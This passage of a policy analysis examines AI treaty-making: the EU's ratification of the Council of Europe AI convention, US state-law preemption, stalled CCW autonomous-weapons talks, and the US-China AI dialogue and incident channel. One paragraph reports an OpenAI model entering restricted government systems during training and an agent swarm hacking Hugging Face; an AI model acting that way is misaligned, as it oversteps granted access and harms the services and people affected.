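None of the EU's 27 member states has signed the convention separately. Under EU law, only the Union can conclude an international agreement that might affect common EU rules or alter their scope, and the AI Act already sets common rules for most of what the convention covers. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, but the convention does not require parties to apply it to national security. This exemption weakened the treaty, but it probably also made it easier for the EU to join without 27 national ratifications.

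That saved a great deal of time. The EU's trade agreement with Canada did need national ratifications. Eight years after signature, several member states still had not ratified it, and most of it applied only provisionally.

The EU acting as one party makes it harder for the convention to enter into force. Its ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member.

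| Group | Eligible | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members in the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Other Council of Europe members | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| The EU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatories from outside Europe | – | 5 | 0 |

In practice, the three ratifications must come from the 19 members outside the EU, of which 15 have signed. If the EU's members had also signed, there would be 42 signatories. If each signatory ratifies at the same steady rate, the expected wait for the third ratification is almost three times as long with 15 signatories as with 42. At a rate of 0.1 a year, it is about two years and two months instead of nine months.

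The threshold can also be met without any of the countries that build the most advanced AI. San Marino, Liechtenstein, Andorra and Uruguay could bring the convention into force. For a limit on AI training, negotiators would do better to name the countries whose ratification is necessary, as was done in the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The limit then couldn't take effect without those countries, but any one of them could block it by not ratifying.

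The EU's declaration on companies is more specific than most diplomatic promises. The EU will implement the AI Act to apply the convention's rules to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Other countries can therefore look up what the EU has promised and watch whether it enforces its own law. But the EU can weaken the promise by amending the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, after dozens of companies had asked for a postponement. The declaration also does not mention training, so it does not address a company that develops a powerful model and keeps it off the European market.

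An agreement to limit training would be harder for the EU to join in this way. If inspectors had to visit military data centres or examine models used by intelligence agencies, the agreement would involve national security, and the member states would probably have to ratify it too. The EU can make promises about commercial AI quickly largely because it leaves military AI to its member states, but a rival would care most about military AI.

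### What Washington can promise

When the United States signed the convention, it had no general federal law comparable to the AI Act, but the states had begun to pass their own laws. In September 2025 California required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a state agency, and New York adopted a similar law in December.

The AI industry and the Trump administration wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, or override them with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding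 from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the dispute continued into the 2026 midterms.

This dispute makes some international promises hard for the federal government to guarantee. Suppose the United States promised to share reports of serious AI incidents, and learned of most incidents through California's law. California could repeal the law, a court could strike it down, or Congress could pre-empt it without replacing it. The United States would then fail to keep its promise, even if nobody in the federal government had decided to break it. The EU has less of this problem because the institutions that ratified the convention also control the law that implements it.

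A national government can ratify a treaty and want to comply with it, but still be unable to keep its promise, as happened in the United States. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty by not telling arrested Mexican citizens that they could contact their consulate, and that American courts must review their cases. President Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas, because Congress had passed no law to carry out the obligation. Texas executed one of the prisoners that August.

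Congress could have prevented this, and it has wide powers to do the same for AI. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law on migratory birds because it carried out a treaty. Lower courts had struck down an earlier law that did not rest on a treaty. The limits on Congress's powers are mostly practical. Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, so it would need federal inspectors or the states' consent.

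A federal clause in the Council of Europe convention lets federal countries reserve the right to accept only obligations that fit their division of powers, provided that the convention binds the central government. Where the states are responsible, the central government must inform them of the rules and encourage them to act. In the United States, this could leave out many of the public bodies that people deal with, since states and cities run most police forces, schools and courts.

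A limit on large training runs would raise fewer of these difficulties. Training a frontier model is interstate commerce, so Congress can regulate it directly, without state action. A state that imposed a stricter limit would not put the country in breach. The division of powers between the federal government and the states would therefore affect whether the Senate approved the treaty more than whether the country could comply with it.

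Pre-empting state AI laws could gain or lose votes in the Senate. A treaty whose implementing law replaced all state AI rules might attract senators who want a single national rulebook, and companies that would rather accept one limit than fifty sets of rules. It might also lose senators who want to protect their own states' laws. The 99 to 1 vote suggests that few senators would openly support removing state protections and offering nothing in return, but it doesn't show how they would vote on a treaty that came with federal safeguards. Foreign negotiators who heard that the Senate was hostile to an AI treaty would need to find out whether senators objected to the limit itself or to its effect on their states' laws.

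## Talks on autonomous weapons under the consensus rule

The Council of Europe left national defence out of its AI treaty. Since 2014, governments have discussed one military use of AI, autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The CCW restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. In November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, although most of the governments taking part wanted one.

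### From informal meetings to a rolling text

The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which any party can attend. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles, which confirmed that international humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles did not ban any weapons.

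Later mandates moved the group slowly towards a treaty text. In 2021 the parties asked it to elaborate "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). By then, 14 states, most of them Latin American, had a more detailed draft protocol (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). A year later, the United States and nine allies submitted rival draft articles based on existing humanitarian law (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

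From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could therefore accept a paragraph in March and reject it in September because it disliked a different one. This makes provisional concessions less risky, but any progress can be undone until the last day.

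The women's peace organisation WILPF (2026) counted over 40 states willing to negotiate from the rolling text when the March 2026 session began, and over 70 when it ended. The UN secretary-general wanted a binding agreement that year, but ThePrint reported that the chair of the talks, In den Bosch, thought states would realistically miss that deadline because even non-binding elements were hard to agree on.

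American and Russian opposition still put the outcome in doubt on the last day of the final session (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*), but the group adopted its report by consensus that day, 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents, says the group agreed that states should use autonomous weapons only under responsible human command, limit the targets, duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop a weapon where feasible. States cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that these elements mostly restate general principles. A ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but was left out of the final text.

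### A conference without an agenda

The group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what came next. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The dispute was about whether observers such as the European Union could speak. Earlier meetings had long allowed this, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates continued the talks informally to get round Russia's veto, Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The conference ended without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure.

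Four versions of the next mandate show how far apart the governments were and what they settled on. The seven countries in the table are Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable than theirs.

| Version | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
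| United States | a non-binding instrument | end of 2029 (first version) | 30 |
| Seven countries | a draft protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Peru's ambassador | a draft protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| Adopted | an instrument of undecided status | 2028 | 20 |

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the changes in wording through the final night. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the sequence fits the other accounts. Peru's version had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday, an instrument with binding and non-binding parts replaced the "protocol". At about two in the morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer specified that any part would be binding.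 Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three both were gone. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, part of the problem was message delay, since the last changes appeared at half past five in the morning Moscow time. But a delegation whose government had already decided to refuse could say the same thing, and the other delegations had no way to check.

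Stanciuc cites a Brazilian diplomat who told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. Without a decision, the expert group would have had no mandate for 2027. That outcome would have been much worse for Brazil than for Russia, so Russia had the stronger bargaining position.

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained afterwards that "diplomats are very slow", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The lack of Russian and American consent seems to explain the outcome more than slowness does. The expert group had already spent three years on the elements of a draft, and Brazil and its six partners had proposed finishing it within a year.

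The adopted mandate still goes further than the 2023 mandate, because the group must now write the instrument itself and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. That recommendation also needs consensus. If the parties adopted a protocol at the end of 2028, it would enter into force six months after 20 states accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took two years and nine months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, binding rules on autonomous weapons would start in the second half of 2031, seventeen years after the first meeting.

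### Why governments support or oppose a treaty

The United States gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It argued that governments could revise a non-binding document more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that well-used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about ratification is reasonable, because treaties can take a long time to enter into force. But the American timetable allowed three years just to write the first version, so speed was probably not the main reason. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and binding rules could restrict the weapons it was created to use.

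Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that Russia cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's own defence interests are immediate, because it is fighting a war in Ukraine in which both armies depend heavily on drones.

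China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese working paper from 2022 counted a weapon as unacceptable only if it had five features at once, including that nobody could stop it after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban with little effect on its own plans for what its military calls "intelligentised" warfare. China abstained when a General Assembly committee voted on autonomous weapons in October 2026.

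India considers a binding treaty premature, does not want rules that stigmatise a technology, and prefers to keep the subject in the CCW. It has tense borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and is developing autonomous systems. Pakistan shares the rivalry with India but has long supported a treaty, and a country that expects to fall behind in an arms race has more reason to want to limit it.

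Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. According to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, cited in Jurist, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. None of the seven countries that led the push is a leading power in military AI, so a ban would probably restrict their forces less than those of the states resisting it.

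Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, as Russia and the United States did. They said France wanted a hybrid document and Germany avoided the word "protocol". Under the consensus rule, a government that opposes a proposal can stay quiet and let another one object. If Russia changed its mind, some of these governments might have to object themselves, so counting open objections understates the opposition.

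A veto also seems unnecessary for a state that only wants to avoid being bound itself. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, and 17 of the 128 parties had not accepted the protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026. Russia could have let the others write a protocol and then stayed out. It presumably blocks negotiations because a treaty would make the weapons less respectable everywhere and put pressure on states that had not joined.

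### The arithmetic of consensus

Suppose that each of *n* states accepts a text with probability 0.98, and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.98ⁿ:

| Number of states | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 0.08 |

For an even chance of consensus among the CCW's 128 parties, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.995.

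States do not decide independently, and assuming that they do can make the estimated chance of consensus too high or too low. Allies, for example, tend to act together. Suppose that 16 of the 128 states form a bloc that objects as a group with probability 0.16, and that the other 112 always accept. The average state still accepts with probability 0.98, but the chance of consensus is 0.84, compared with 0.08 if states decided independently.

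Opposition can also be persistent. In the General Assembly committee's vote of October 2026, 5 of the 177 states that voted or abstained were against the text, so about 97 per cent did not oppose it, which is close to the figure in the example. But the five included Russia and the United States, and it was already clear that they would oppose a treaty mandate in Geneva three weeks later, so the chance of consensus on one was close to zero.

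This affects whether it is worth trying again. If decisions were independent, both between states and from one year to the next, ten yearly attempts among 128 states would give a 54 per cent chance of at least one success. But if the same government objects every year, ten attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one.

Negotiators also change the text until it passes, as they did on the last night in Geneva. A model that multiplies each state's probability of accepting a fixed text leaves this out. A more realistic model would let the most reluctant state determine how strong the text can be, as the most reluctant legislature did in the example with several vetoes. That state's position could shift at some hazard rate, for instance when an election brings in a new government.

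### Ways round the veto

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can stop a resolution there. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | for |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | for |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | against |
| October 2026 (committee stage) | 163 | 5 | 9 | against |

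The United States changed its vote after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. India moved the other way, from voting against in 2023 to abstaining in 2024.

The 2026 resolution called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations, but it could not oblige them to. The Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and five days later the Assembly adopted the same treaty by 154 votes to 3. Majority voting ended the delay, but some large states were still reluctant to join. China, India and Russia abstained, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

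Governments can also negotiate outside the forum. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to sign a full ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it that December. The treaty entered into force in March 1999. Løvold thinks that states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to do something similar.

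The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the landmine treaty. Their absence has weakened it among its members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Japan raised the same worry about autonomous weapons in 2024, telling the United Nations that effective rules need all the states with advanced technology to take part. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, China and North Korea would restrict Japan but not these neighbours.

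A third option is to give up legal force in the hope of attracting the main military powers. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce political declarations that any government can endorse. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first one in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and the United States and China did not. The REAIM texts needed neither consensus nor ratification, so procedure cannot explain why the two countries declined to sign.

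A rough calculation helps to compare a fast treaty among willing states with a slow one that includes everyone. Suppose the fast treaty takes effect in two years and covers a share *s* of the world's autonomous weapons. Over ten years it provides 8*s* years of full coverage. The slow treaty covers every weapon, but it has a constant yearly hazard of taking effect:

| Yearly hazard of the slow treaty taking effect | Expected years of full coverage within ten years | Share the fast treaty must cover to do as well |
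|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 27% |
| 0.10 | 3.7 | 46% |

The talks have gone twelve years without a mandate to negotiate, so one of the lower hazard rates (the yearly chance that the talks succeed) seems more plausible. That favours leaving the forum, even if a treaty made outside it covers only a modest share of the weapons.

The calculation assumes that one state's restraint is worth the same regardless of which other states join. That is roughly right for landmines, which injure civilians wherever an army lays them. It is a poor assumption for a limit on training advanced AI, which would achieve little without the United States or China. But those two countries could start a training limit alone, without the consent of 126 other governments.

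## The talks on AI between the United States and China

Officials from the United States and China first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. By the end of November 2026, their governments had agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government had publicly proposed a limit on AI training. Nothing they agreed to needed a vote in a legislature, so ratification cannot explain why the talks have moved slowly.

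### More than two years between meetings

Both sides called the Geneva meeting "constructive", according to China Daily. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China seemed to see the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations. But the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

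In August 2024, China's account of talks between its top diplomat, Wang Yi, and the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, pointed to a second round of talks on AI (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). That round did not take place before President Biden left office, but he and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that November that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) calls this a signed agreement, but it was a sentence that each government included in its own account of the meeting.

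President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September, during trade talks.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
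|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | – |
| 28 August 2024 | Wang–Sullivan talks end; China points to a second round | 106 |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi make the nuclear statement | 80 |
| 15 May 2026 | Trump's visit to Beijing ends | 545 |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He discuss AI in New York | 128 |
| 25 September 2026 | Xi's visit to Washington ends with an agreed dialogue and incident channel | 5 |
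| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | 55 |

Officials went 859 days without a formal AI meeting, 251 of them under Biden and 608 under Trump. A new administration needs time to prepare, but that is unlikely to take 20 months. Werbach attributes the delay under Trump to his administration's view of AI as a race that could and should be won. Biden's administration had thought the United States could lead the race but not necessarily win it. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no official AI dialogue followed.

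American and Chinese officials took 128 days to hold talks after their leaders agreed to them. The previous time, they took 181 days, from Biden and Xi's agreement in California in November 2023 to the Geneva meeting. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but four to six months is a long time to arrange talks, and it is about as long as Gan's pause model allows for responding to a violation.

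In 2026 the pace of the talks has followed the schedule of the leaders' meetings. After meetings in May, September and November, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The gaps between these four meetings are 132, 56 and about 25 days. If a question arose on a random day in this period, the average wait for the next meeting would be about 50 days, because a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. With one meeting a year, the average wait would be six months.

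### Two texts of one agreement

The United States proposed the incident channel at the New York talks. A day later, Beijing had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By the end of the week it had. Each government then published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them both:

| | White House | China's State Council |
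|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | the countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but that the Chinese text does not use it. The difference may be only one of taste, but an official deciding whether to report a malfunction in an ordinary AI system might consider it an AI incident but not a "super intelligence" incident.

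In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda than either text did. He expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary mentioned neither subject. In September, China's foreign ministry had said that the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

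The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes. The two governments issued parallel announcements, so they have no joint document to consult if they later disagree about what they promised.

### Whether the November session took place

On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date for the next exchange, and they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what counted as a reportable incident (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. By early December there was no public sign that officials had held a separate session or that the channel was working.

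Officials may have met quietly, perhaps alongside the Shenzhen summit. Both texts promised only an "exchange", so either government could also say that the leaders' conversation fulfilled the promise. But the two presidents probably did not settle the details of an alert system, which were the part of the agreement that most needed a meeting.

### A pledge that nobody wrote down

The main AI news from Shenzhen came from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

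The first of these promises would cover a drone's choice of target, but the last would allow the drone to choose its own targets throughout an operation that a general had ordered.

The pledge appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

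The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower than the new pledge but stronger, because both governments published it and it concerned one specific decision. The new pledge would cover far more if the broadest version were right, but either government could deny having agreed to that version. On the day Bessent described the pledge, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, a position consistent with the pledge only if the pledge is loose.

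### Slow lines and unanswered ones

Governments have built direct lines before because they feared slow communication. On 26 October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter offering a way out of the Cuban missile crisis. Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it. Before Kennedy had replied, Khrushchev made a second, tougher demand, which Moscow broadcast by radio.

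The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link on 20 June 1963, and it opened 71 days later, on 30 August. It carried written messages by teleprinter, which left less room for misunderstanding than a telephone call between leaders who needed interpreters. Operators sent test messages every hour, so both sides knew that the line worked. For the AI channel, 71 days from the end of the Washington summit was 5 December 2026.

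A direct telephone line between governments does not help if one side does not answer. On 4 February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to China's defence minister. China refused, although the two defence ministries had agreed on a telephone link fifteen years earlier. China's ministry said that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for a call. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) gives an example from 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

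In 1962, slow transmission delayed a reply that the other government wanted to send. In 2023, China chose not to talk, so better equipment would not have helped. The refusal may have been a protest, or the leadership may not have decided what to say. A sender who hears nothing cannot tell at first whether a reply is on its way.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the other government is willing to answer an alert, and that a willing government takes three hours to reply on average, at a constant hazard rate. After *t* hours of silence, the chance that an answer is still coming is

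*ae*⁻ᵗ/ᵐ / (*ae*⁻ᵗ/ᵐ + 1 − *a*)

where *a* is the chance that the government is willing to answer and *m* is the average reply time. The table compares this line with a faster one and with one that the other government is more willing to answer:

| Willing to answer | Average reply time | Answer within six hours | Answer still coming after six hours of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours | 69% | 35% |
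| 80% | 1 hour | 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 3 hours | 82% | 72% |

Tripling the line's speed raises the chance of an answer within six hours to almost 80 per cent, and further increases in speed cannot raise it above that. Greater willingness to answer raises the chance slightly more, even at the old speed. With the faster line, a sender who has received no answer after six hours can be almost certain that the other government has chosen not to reply. This is useful to know, but in a crisis the sender may take it as a sign of hostility.

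### Who would answer, and what would trigger an alert

Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither runs a crisis centre. An alert sent from Washington at noon in winter reaches Beijing at one in the morning, so both governments need staff on duty at all hours who can wake someone with the authority to reply. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two countries would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Sun thinks they could set these up without first trusting each other, as long as they recognise that they share some vulnerabilities.

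Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They see it as proof that the two countries can sustain a narrow dialogue with regular meetings. But China called off those meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Regular meetings may build habits that help in a small incident, but they may not survive a serious political dispute.

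The threshold for an alert is also unclear. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of "serious" ones. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal training exercise entered restricted parts of an Australian government service that reports health statistics, though the company found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither incident was aimed at China. The Hugging Face attack might still have justified a warning, since a swarm that could break into one platform could break into others. The Australian incident seems too small to justify one, but if a Chinese ministry found an American model in its own systems, it would probably assume that someone had sent it.

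Misunderstanding of this kind is the best argument for the channel. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A government should then send an alert if

*pL* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the rival would otherwise mistake the accident for an attack, *L* is the damage if it does, and *c* is the cost of revealing the incident. If *L* is 100 and *c* is 3, an alert is worth sending only when the chance of a mistake is above 3 per cent. For an accident that the rival will never notice, *p* is close to zero. The channel would therefore mostly carry news of incidents that had already crossed a border, and very little about dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory, which might be the more valuable warning.

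Revealing an incident could do a government serious harm. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that the United States should keep talking because it would otherwise lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument is reasonable for an American audience that distrusts the talks, but it would give a Chinese official who read it good reason to report as little as possible.

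Companies would usually know about an incident before governments did. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. California's AI law normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unless companies warned the federal government sooner, Beijing could learn of an incident two weeks late, even if the government's alert took only minutes to arrive. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents generally require operators to report serious ones within four hours, but they were written for network failures and may not cover a model that misbehaves in testing.

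### Pressures in Washington

Trump's public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). At the September summit Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but he opposed global regulation that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

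Washington's policy changed before Trump's language did. Bessent proposed the alert system only six days after the "hoax" remark. In September, a Chinese negotiator who relied on Trump's speeches would have expected less from Washington than it offered. By November, a negotiator relying on them would have reached two opposite conclusions on the same day.

American agencies also differ in their approach to China. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of running "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on the models' output, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China called the accusation groundless. The New York talks opened twelve days after the accusation. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's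 access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview, he played down differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip controls, though he had earlier voiced them himself.

Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer in exchange for stricter AI commitments, but Congress makes that offer harder. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chip sales to China. If it became law, a president who promised chips might be unable to deliver them, which Putnam called involuntary defection. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called Chinese AI models a security risk and recommended barring them from federal contract work (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese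 open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). A narrow alert system can survive this opposition because it needs no money or votes, but an agreement that traded chips for inspections would need much more support in Congress.

### Pressures in Beijing

China's internal disagreements are harder to see, but responsibility for the talks has moved. In 2024 the ministries for science, industry and economic planning and the internet regulator played supporting roles. By September 2026 a vice-premier responsible for the economy led the talks, and the commerce ministry announced them as the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the reporter to the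 "competent department" without naming it (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*).

Ministries in every country refer reporters to other offices, so this exchange is weak evidence. But a change of lead agency could slow the technical work, because trade officials would have to get answers from the regulators who understand AI models. It would also tie the AI talks to tariffs, so if the trade truce broke down, the AI meetings could be cancelled even if nobody had objected to anything said about AI.

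China's leaders also want AI for economic growth, and their "AI Plus" programme promotes its use across industry. Beijing says it takes safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up with the United States. A limit on training would be such a measure if it preserved the American lead. An agreement under which both countries tested models before release would be easier for China to accept, since it already requires companies to register algorithms and submit public chatbots for assessment.

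On 16 October, three weeks after the Washington summit, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). Depending on how officials apply the rules, Chinese experts might need permission to share some testing methods with Americans. The controls also give Beijing something to bargain with, as its controls on rare earths have.

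### Conflicting interests as a rival explanation

Perhaps delay and domestic politics matter little in these talks because the two governments want different things. Werbach argues that many dangerous uses of advanced AI, such as finding unknown software flaws or disrupting an enemy's systems, also have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give them up. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) reports that participants in an unofficial dialogue in October 2025 agreed that both countries saw AI as a core source of future competitiveness.

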